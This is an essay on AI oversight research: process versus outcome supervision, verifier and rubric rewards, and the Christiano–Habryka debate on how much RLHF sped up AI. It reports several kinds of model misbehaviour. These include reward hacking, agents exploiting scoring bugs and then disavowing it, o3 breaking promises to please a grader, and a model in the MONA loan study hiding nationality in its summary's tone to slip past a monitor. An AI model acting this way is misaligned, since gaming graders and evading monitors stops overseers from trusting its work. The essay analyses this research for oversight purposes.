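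DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for proofs, had a model write proofs for them, and paid mathematicians to grade a sample. A proof got 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list a proof's issues and then grade it. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematician's, so it earned half the reward for giving 0.5 to a proof the mathematician had graded 0.

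*The check on the verifier.* The verifier could earn full marks under this reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaws. DeepSeek therefore had experts grade the verifier's criticisms, and trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the problems were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly, rather than better ones.

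*The prover.* The final model writes a proof and then an assessment of it, and the verifier marks both. Leaving aside a formatting check, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns a reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment accurately explains its flaws, and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing its errors before it submits. Without this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

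As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so DeepSeek automated the labelling too. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every problem it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no real problem turned up, it received a 1. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

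Using a large amount of computing per problem, the model fully solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these results, so they don't depend on the judgments of the verifier used to train the model.

DeepSeek's system is some of the best evidence for the adoption argument. DeepSeek built it to get better mathematics, but it has two features that oversight researchers want. It rewards honest admission of error and includes a check on the checker. However, DeepSeek took humans out of the process as soon as the automated labels were good enough.

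For less formal work, developers now use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade the work. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), for example, trains agents to write research reports. A judge model marks each criterion from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the weighted average of these marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a report gets 4 on a criterion with weight 3, 2 on one with weight 2, and 0 on one with weight 1, its rubric reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The rubric reward makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of search.

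The newest reports on large models describe combining such graders with rules. *GLM-5* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that act as judges. The rules are precise but limited in scope, and the generative judges are harder to exploit but less consistent. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes sending each piece of an agent's work to rules, a rubric grader or both, and using a judge model when a rule fails to run.

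DeepSeek has gone further by dropping the conventional RLHF reward model, a separate model that outputs a single number. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for work that is easy to check. For everything else, the model in training grades the work using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its grading along with its answers. DeepSeek wrote that this makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations. The company has thus kept RLHF's idea of training on judgements of quality but dropped most of the human raters.

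What a grader learns depends on which part of its output the developer checks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains graders to match the median marks of several frontier models and deliberately leaves their written reasoning unsupervised. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge writes its own principles and criticisms, whereas in Constitutional AI people wrote the principles. During reinforcement learning, the judge is rewarded when its final scores match known preferences. Under both designs, a grader can give the right mark for invented reasons, which is the loophole DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to close. Invented reasons are a serious problem for a person who wants to know what is wrong with the work, though they hardly matter to a developer who uses only the mark.

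Rubrics haven't solved reward hacking either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it, and two other 2026 studies address the same problem. DeepSeek's original complaint about learned scorers still applies, but for work with no answer key, the alternative is often no training signal.

Step scores are also coming back for agents. An agent may take hundreds of actions before it succeeds or fails, and the final result gives little information about which actions helped. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* describes process reward models for web browsing and other agent tasks, and adds step scores from a general-purpose model that needs no special training. *RLVP* (2026) warns that most learned rewards of this kind are fragile when a model trains hard against them, and recommends rewarding steps that a program can check. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) also uses verifiable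 process rewards. Developers seem willing to return to process supervision where outcomes give too weak a signal, and they prefer forms without human labels.

### Whether process supervision was ever a commitment

Safety researchers argued over this history in July 2025, in an online discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper that urged developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a model's written reasoning. One commenter recalled that a few years earlier, safety researchers had broadly agreed that process-based training should take priority over outcome-based training. Anthropic had described learning from processes as perhaps the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had made similar arguments.

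The commenter thought the idea had gone out of fashion mainly because outcome-based training worked better than process-based training. The feared harms had also been slow to appear. Models trained on outcomes did a lot of reward hacking, but their reasoning was still mostly readable, so people could often see them doing it. The commenter concluded that developers will break a safety rule if it blocks important capabilities and breaking it poses no serious, immediate danger. A rule against training models to make their written reasoning look good might fail for the same reason.

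Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, disagreed about the history. He recalled that there had never been a real line to cross, except perhaps at Anthropic. By his account, perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had favoured process-based training for safety reasons. Many people at OpenAI had explicitly wanted to avoid it for safety reasons, because rewarding a model's written reasoning might teach it to write reasoning that looks good. Another commenter similarly recalled that some safety researchers had tried to hold the line but most hadn't.

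Shah's account makes the episode weaker evidence that companies break safety commitments, since few people had made one. It is still good evidence about the adoption argument, which did not rely on commitments. OpenAI's researchers had hoped process supervision would spread because it performed better. For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, that advantage disappeared before the method became standard, and developers then had a self-interested reason to use outcome rewards instead.

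A safety researcher who hopes developers will adopt a method for its performance therefore has to identify which part of it produces the gain. The prover in DeepSeekMath-V2 uses criticism to repair its proofs, so DeepSeek has a reason to keep that criticism accurate. When a grader is used only for its score, however, a developer can drop its explanation without losing performance. Developers can likewise drop human raters once AI judges are good enough.

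Shah still favoured process-based training, and Google DeepMind had recently published an experimental version called MONA. He said he would never have objected to outcome rewards on short tasks with checkable answers. He worried about long tasks whose results are hard to judge, where a model has more room to reach a good-looking outcome by means nobody wanted. He saw signs that developers would use outcome rewards there too, but thought the question was still open because reasoning models were only about a year old. The agent research of 2026 hasn't settled the question. *RLVP* reports that checkable outcomes are still central to many tests of agents, even as developers look for ways to reward intermediate steps.

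## Whether methods adopted for performance also give oversight

If developers keep only the parts of an oversight method that raise performance, the method gives lasting oversight only if those parts also help people supervise. The DeepMind study of school arithmetic by Uesato and colleagues is a good test of this because they counted wrong answers and bad reasoning separately.

Their simplest comparison, described earlier, found similar shares of wrong answers under the two kinds of feedback but different shares of bad reasoning. The pattern held when each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and an outcome reward model helped pick one:

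| What the solution-writing model learned from | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Human-written solutions cut bad reasoning by about two-thirds but improved accuracy by less than two percentage points. People also had to write hundreds of tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with one to four for a final answer alone. A company that cared only about correct answers would have had little reason to pay for them.

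The third row is more encouraging for the adoption argument. Nobody labelled steps for that system, yet it made fewer mistakes in both its final answers and its reasoning than the system that learned from final answers alone. The outcome reward model had in effect learned to recognise sound steps, so training against its scores was a rough substitute for process supervision.

The figures for bad reasoning are noisy, though. They come from 200 problems per system, and the 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to find a mistake, or as high as 22.8% if one was enough. The result may also be specific to mathematics.

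The study's headline figure, a fall in bad reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares the team's best system with the best earlier result, which came from a different and much larger model. The 3.4% system learned from human-written solutions and then trained against an outcome reward model, so it used both process and outcome feedback. The fall therefore can't be attributed to process supervision alone.

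Better reasoning did have one benefit for a human supervisor that a test of final answers would miss. Declining the 30% of questions the scorer was least confident about cut the error rate about fivefold for models that had learned from human-written solutions, but only threefold for the model that had learned from final answers. The scorer's confidence was apparently a better guide to which answers to trust when the reasoning was sound, although Uesato and colleagues weren't sure why.

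### Do oversight benchmarks measure anything but ability?

The main statistical support for the sceptical position comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. Their title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks, who had earlier written about capabilities externalities with Mazeika, is one of the co-authors. The team wanted to know whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests) measure anything distinct from general ability, and went about it in three steps:

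1. They put the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks into a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, called the first principal component. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its results. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models, and ran from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B in the examples they list.
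3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

With no ties among n models, the Spearman correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark. The squared rank differences add up to 4, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80%. A safety benchmark with a correlation that high ranks models in mostly the same order as a capability test.

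Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low, and their capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They examined two datasets often used in scalable oversight experiments. Scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a 77.7% correlation with capability, and scores on QuALITY, which asks about long passages of text, had an 88.8% correlation. Scores on both also correlated with the compute used to train a model. Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capabilities. They also complained that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to mean process feedback and better mathematics scores.

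That complaint is fair when applied to the best-known evidence for a negative tax. This analysis defines capability by 12 benchmarks, including MATH, the problem set on which OpenAI showed that process supervision performed better, and GSM8K, the set of school problems in the DeepMind study. An improvement on either is therefore a capability improvement by definition, and separate evidence is needed to show that it also helps anyone supervise a model.

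The conclusion about methods is weaker, because the correlation describes how well different models answer the questions themselves. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to test whether a method for checking one model's answers helps a non-expert reach the right answer more often. Suppose the non-expert is right 60% of the time after reading the model's answers, and 70% of the time when also using the method (invented figures). The method raises accuracy by 10 percentage points with the model held constant. GPQA's correlation with capability would still be 77.7% if the method made no difference.

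Ren and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they discuss calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true. It can be split into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement term

The Brier score's refinement term shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. If one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, its refinement term is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%, its term is 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a much better (lower) score. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it is misleading for comparing models. But Ren and colleagues accept that it may isolate calibration when researchers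 compare techniques on a single model. Likewise, GPQA could be a good setting for comparing oversight methods even if it is a bad way to rank models for safety.

They reply that norms like "hold the model constant" don't last. Early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs proposed metrics that controlled for ability, but later work drifted away from them. Once a benchmark is popular, the easiest way to improve a score is often to build a more capable model. They would rather use measures with the control built in, such as the calibration error on its own, which had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on the same language test. This is a good argument about what companies will report and what grant-makers will fund, but it doesn't show that a checking method fails to help the person using it.

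More ability doesn't seem to fix the failures that oversight is supposed to catch, either. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −66.8% between capability and a benchmark for avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), so the more capable chat models were generally more sycophantic. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the model evaluator METR, reports that agents exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. If models already understand what users want, improving that understanding won't help much.

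### Rewarding steps without rewarding what follows

Advocates of process supervision hoped that training a model on step rewards would give it less reason to follow plans that people wouldn't approve of. According to *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), step rewards alone don't do this.

Their explanation is based on how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Ordinarily, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for every later reward that follows from it. A model can therefore learn steps that look good to the overseer and also set up an illegitimate reward later. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this multi-step reward hacking. It takes at least two steps, each necessary for the high reward but not sufficient alone.

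Their alternative, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two training objectives are roughly:

ordinary training: value of an action = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: value of an action = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful, so it gets no reward for setting up a trick that would work later.

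Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in three settings. In each, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in how far ahead they optimized.

In the first, a small Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. This grade counted for a tenth as much as the code's success in passing the tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct and earn 0.1 each, but the model's code passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones (the pass rates are invented). Ordinary training values the thorough tests at 0.7 and the trivial ones at 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA values both at 0.1, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

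That is roughly what happened. Ordinary training produced simple tests, high measured rewards and code that did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards and better code. Both models tried the cheating strategy during training, but MONA didn't reinforce it. The setup was somewhat artificial, since the researchers had left the model room to improve by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

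The second setting is closer to the worry about hidden reasoning. The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor almost never caught it doing so.

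The ordinary model had learned to convey the forbidden information through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Changing the nationality labels across many applications made the ordinary model's performance collapse, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The MONA model's performance hardly changed, and it scored about as well as it could without the forbidden information.

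The reward for good loan decisions was enough to produce a hidden code, even without pressure from the monitor to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the penalty for mentioning nationality, so the model earned a reward for doing so, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before training, and that this shaped what it learned.

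The third setting was a simple grid game with no language model. The agent is meant to push one block into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the game. But the agent can score twice by first covering the camera with one of the blocks. Agents that planned only one step ahead and relied on approval didn't do this, while agents with a longer horizon did. Even when the researchers added noise to the approval, they could find a horizon long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to discover how to cover the camera.

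Both methods used the same feedback, so these results separate two ideas that people tend to combine under the term "process supervision". One is to score each step, and the other is to stop later results from influencing what the model learns about earlier steps. Scoring steps had seemed to improve performance in mathematics, but the safety benefit in these experiments came from blocking the influence of later results.

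Another experiment further weakens the adoption argument. Farquhar and colleagues automated the overseer's judgement by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its result as the approval for the step. Reward hacking returned, as the model again conveyed nationality through tone and the frozen copy acted on it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude approval that depends on observing an action's consequences, which rules out several ways of generating step scores automatically.

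Step scores computed from final outcomes are among the cheapest. For example, the formula that Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved can replace step labels scores a step by how much it raises the expected final reward. Such scores suit a company that wants performance without paying for human labels, but they bring the incentives of outcome supervision back into every step. Reviving process reward models with automatic scores would therefore not fully undo the loss to oversight from their decline, because it would not restore the protection that MONA aims for.

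### What the protection costs

MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't try to maximise total reward. In the programming experiment its real performance was better, so the alignment tax was positive when measured by training reward but negative when measured by what the developer wanted. A developer who had the separate, better tests could train on those instead, while one without them would see only that MONA had lowered the score. Commercial self-interest would therefore encourage MONA least where nobody can detect the cheating, which is the situation MONA is meant for.

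Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. For now, they advise watching for reward hacking and fixing the reward when hacking appears. They suggest considering MONA once those fixes stop working, or where even a low rate of disguised failure is intolerable. They also say that MONA does nothing about reward hacks that take a single step, including sycophancy. In the programming task, a model could still cheat within one step by writing code that returned the expected answer to each test.

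How much performance MONA gives up depends on how well the overseer can judge an action in advance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA would find the best possible behaviour if the overseer's approval equalled the true long-run value of each action. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from that point on, MONA does at least as well as the expert. MONA loses performance when the overseer can't recognise good actions. Their example is a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant, and MONA would probably never have learned it.

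The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expects that loss to become enormous. He was discussing an earlier proposal for process-based supervision that is essentially the same idea as MONA. In his view the tax might be zero or negative for current systems, which aren't very good at working things out for themselves, but very high for AI capable of transforming society. Such a system might be unable to do anything important at all. He gives three main reasons:

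- An agent deep into a project knows far more about it than someone who audits one step. Imagine an agent that has spent months designing an engine and proposes to repeat a test at a slightly lower temperature. The auditor has to tell this from a thousand similar proposals that would achieve nothing, and might need to redo much of the project to do so.
- Hard projects depend on finding out what you don't know. An auditor can't see what the agent is unsure about, so training rewards requests for information that *look* useful instead of requests that resolve its real uncertainties.
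- Some of the best actions have reasons that people can't follow, as in the Go example.

Byrnes does think the method would solve a narrower problem, which is that ordinary training may reinforce an agent's small, harmful steps towards gaining power if they help with the task and nobody notices them. But he doubts it would stop a capable agent from developing long-term goals of its own. He also warns that his argument assumes a future AI built around planning and reinforcement learning, and might not apply to language models.

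An overseer could address the first two reasons by getting help from AI assistants, a research team or even a prediction market. Judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one. Farquhar and colleagues point out, however, that this help can bring the original problem back. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal in the summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent was cheating. The overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding it. More powerful help makes the tax smaller, but the overseer has to trust a helper that someone must also supervise.

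Nobody has tested Byrnes's forecast directly. The language-model experiments on MONA involved two steps and a small model, so they can't show what happens over months of work by a system that knows more than its overseers. His first reason seems the hardest to rebut, because it assumes only that the agent knows more about its project than the auditor does. If he is right, evidence of a negative tax on today's models is a poor guide to the tax on the models people most want to oversee.

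### Models that work for their grader

Graders are now central to how developers improve reasoning models, so it matters what a model learns from them besides how to do the task. It might learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

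The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different collection of invented documents. One collection implied that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted the opposite, and the other swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies the same task. If the behaviour changes between copies to match the grader's supposed preference, they call the model reward-seeking. They used documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognise a test and act accordingly.

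They applied this to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to finish its work:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
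|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The documents often mentioned honesty, which probably lowered the rate of broken promises regardless of what the grader was said to reward, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, later versions of the model favored the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with those of users or developers. When the conflict was between two other parties, the model's leanings changed comparatively little during training, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more suggestible. The trend toward the grader was stronger on some evaluations than on others.

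A separate experiment compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, with a version trained to exploit its tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the retrained version.

These results give reason to doubt that better graders will produce oversight as a by-product. Reinforcement learning against a grader improves performance, but it may also train the model to aim for whatever the grader rewards. In that case, a good score on a later safety test is weaker evidence of safety, because a reward-seeking model would also score well. Extra safety training might only teach such a model what graders reward in more situations. Højmark and colleagues worry most about what the model does when no grader is present or when the grader is easy to fool.

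The same results can be read more hopefully. The late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a grader that actually does so can have a strong effect. The study also tested unfinished versions that had no safety training. It didn't compare step feedback with outcome feedback, so it can't show whether process supervision would have led to less reward-seeking. Process supervision still uses a grader, though, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to manipulate the person who approves its actions.

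Reading the model's reasoning helps to some extent. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least some cases, the motive did not appear in the written reasoning. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make that reasoning even less informative, because the model may learn to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it.

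Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how leading models behave as agents. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in the tracker's 25 scenarios for reward hacking, the cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and that several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

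A spread that wide suggests that developers have a lot of influence over how much their models cheat, and that capable agents don't have to cheat often. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since customers don't want an agent that only pretends to finish its work. That supports the adoption argument, at least for cheating that customers can notice. But we can't tell from the rates which training methods made the difference, or whether the models that cheat least would behave as well if they thought nobody was checking.

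Counting the cheating is itself an oversight problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. To find these cases, AISI uses a language model that monitors each agent's reasoning and actions, which it checked against examples people had identified by hand. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds.

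## How much spillover speeds up AI progress

An oversight method can make powerful AI arrive sooner even if it gives people little oversight, and sceptics count that as the main harm of spillover. Few of them have estimated how much sooner. The most detailed estimates come from an online argument in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about whether developing RLHF had been a mistake. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to early 2021 and led its RLHF work on language models for part of that time, defended the research. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought it had sped up AI far more than its defenders admitted.

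### What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called these wild guesses, but they are consistent with each other, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

He expected spillover to be small in general, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed anything up. He also thought RLHF had mattered little to companies' revenue so far, because training a model to imitate examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and other quick fixes could close much of the remaining gap. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then other developers would have an obvious reason to work on it.

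Habryka replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and said ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He equated ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

Christiano thought the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, but that people hadn't noticed until OpenAI put it in a free chat window. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. As evidence about RLHF itself, he cited two OpenAI models for software developers, one trained on good examples and the other with RLHF. The comparisons he had seen showed real but modest differences. He thought a ChatGPT trained on good dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

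One other reader had run small Turing tests on the model without RLHF and found its conversation unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Another also noticed a big improvement, but attributed it to ChatGPT's longer memory within a conversation, which may have nothing to do with RLHF.

Habryka thought he had better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some of its users. If Microsoft had trained it only on examples, as one well-informed commenter guessed, then a company needed RLHF to make a chatbot it could sell. But another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. Habryka agreed that this was plausible and offered to bet on what would happen if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney without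 RLHF.

Sydney does show a weakness in Christiano's evidence. Comparing average answers reveals little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which matters a lot to a large company. But Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without creating any public excitement. RLHF may have been necessary for a product like ChatGPT, but drawing in the money also took OpenAI's decision to release one.

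### From $10 billion to weeks

The $10 billion figure sounded wildly high to Christiano until Habryka explained what he was comparing it with. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including internal spending by companies like Google and Microsoft. He guessed that this total varied by about 50% between years, and that about half of the variation depended on which products took off. By that estimate, $50–125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount. He thought this was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product so far.

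Christiano then agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%, which is $10 billion as a share of Habryka's totals. He estimated that a lasting increase of that size would bring AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) forward by 1–2 weeks, and a single-year increase by less than a week. Allowing for everything else, he thought the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by 1–4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

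| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's effect on AI investment | 2–5% plausible | About $10 billion |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | Small | At least half |
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The figures in the last row are for ChatGPT, so those for RLHF alone are lower. If RLHF accounts for half the effect, Habryka's figure would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave no separate figure for RLHF, but his view implies that it accounts for a small part of the one to four weeks.

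The investment totals are doubtful. One reader calculated that $50 billion from each of four big technology companies would exceed most of their profits and pay for about 55,000 extra staff and their equipment at each company. The reader instead guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a share of a much larger total, so a smaller total also makes the $10 billion harder to believe.

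### What they still disagreed about

Much of the remaining gap comes from how Habryka thought the money would be spent. He expected the investment that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and guessed, though he was very unsure, that this made it three to five times as harmful per dollar. He had previously guessed that ordinary AI applications speed up AGI a tenth as much per dollar as research aimed at it. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for the extra investment by three to five gives three to ten weeks.

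He also gave some weight to the unlikely but much worse possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He worried more about the number of companies racing than about the lost weeks. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the specialist labs, and that their commitment to AI would make it harder for governments to regulate. Another commenter thought the opposite could happen, since large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and a sudden run of breakthroughs might turn the public towards regulation. These effects are hard to convert into a number of weeks gained or lost.

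The hardest question to settle was whether others would have done the same work anyway. Christiano wanted to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, instead of treating the whole $10 billion as new. He was sure that somebody would have used RLHF eventually. He thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and liked making useful things. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have been talked out of it. He wanted to see examples of RLHF teams with no link to Christiano's circle. Apart from Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, he knew of no capabilities-focused lab that had set one up. DeepMind had in fact presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. OpenAI was therefore not the only lab using RLHF,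 but Sparrow isn't quite the independent case Habryka asked for, because one of its senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had run the language-model work at OpenAI before Christiano.

A commenter argued from replaceability that Christiano's work on RLHF did no good if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims. He said his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, which let safety researchers move on earlier to harder problems that build on it, such as debate. If the work did speed up AI, he said, that harm still had to be weighed against the benefits.

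This answer works only if the early start produced useful results. Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods had mostly not worked on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to produce interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that work on smaller models. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. It reduces the benefit of RLHF research but does not increase the speed-up.

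### A general estimate

Christiano also estimated the effect of safety research as a whole. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to spillover, he expected them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that even 10% more researchers working directly on capabilities might speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends heavily on computing power. Safety researchers should add less because they aren't aiming at capabilities. At a 1% faster pace, ten years of progress would take about five weeks less.

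Safety researchers may speed up AI progress more than the average researcher does. One commenter argued that they supply some of the most valuable ideas in the field because they are unusually willing to imagine what AGI would look like and to design for it. The commenter gave RLHF as the main example, and expected interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, to lead to better model designs too.

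Christiano agreed that safety researchers had plenty of interesting ideas, but thought most were irrelevant to progress. He believed the field consistently overrated cleverness and underrated spending money on larger models. People concerned about safety had probably sped up AI most by correcting that mistake early, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that on purpose, expecting a big advance in capabilities, so it wasn't spillover.

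His distinction excludes a large source of speed-up from the spillover count, but it doesn't resolve the sceptics' worry. If people join a lab for safety reasons and then help to scale up its models, they speed up progress whether or not anyone classes that as a by-product. The under-1% figure seems reasonable as an average, but it is a poor guide to any single method because a few successes probably account for most of the total. Christiano also said that people should check the facts of each case.

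### From process supervision to reasoning models

Hunter Lightman, lead author on OpenAI's 2023 process supervision paper, belonged to a team called MathGen. In a talk hosted by OpenAI that year, he said the team's core question was how to improve a language model's mathematical reasoning, and he discussed the alignment tax only near the end, as an implication of the results. Leike, an alignment researcher, was one of the paper's ten authors. But the team's stated goal was better reasoning, so at least part of the gain was intended, and OpenAI would probably have pursued it without the safety argument.

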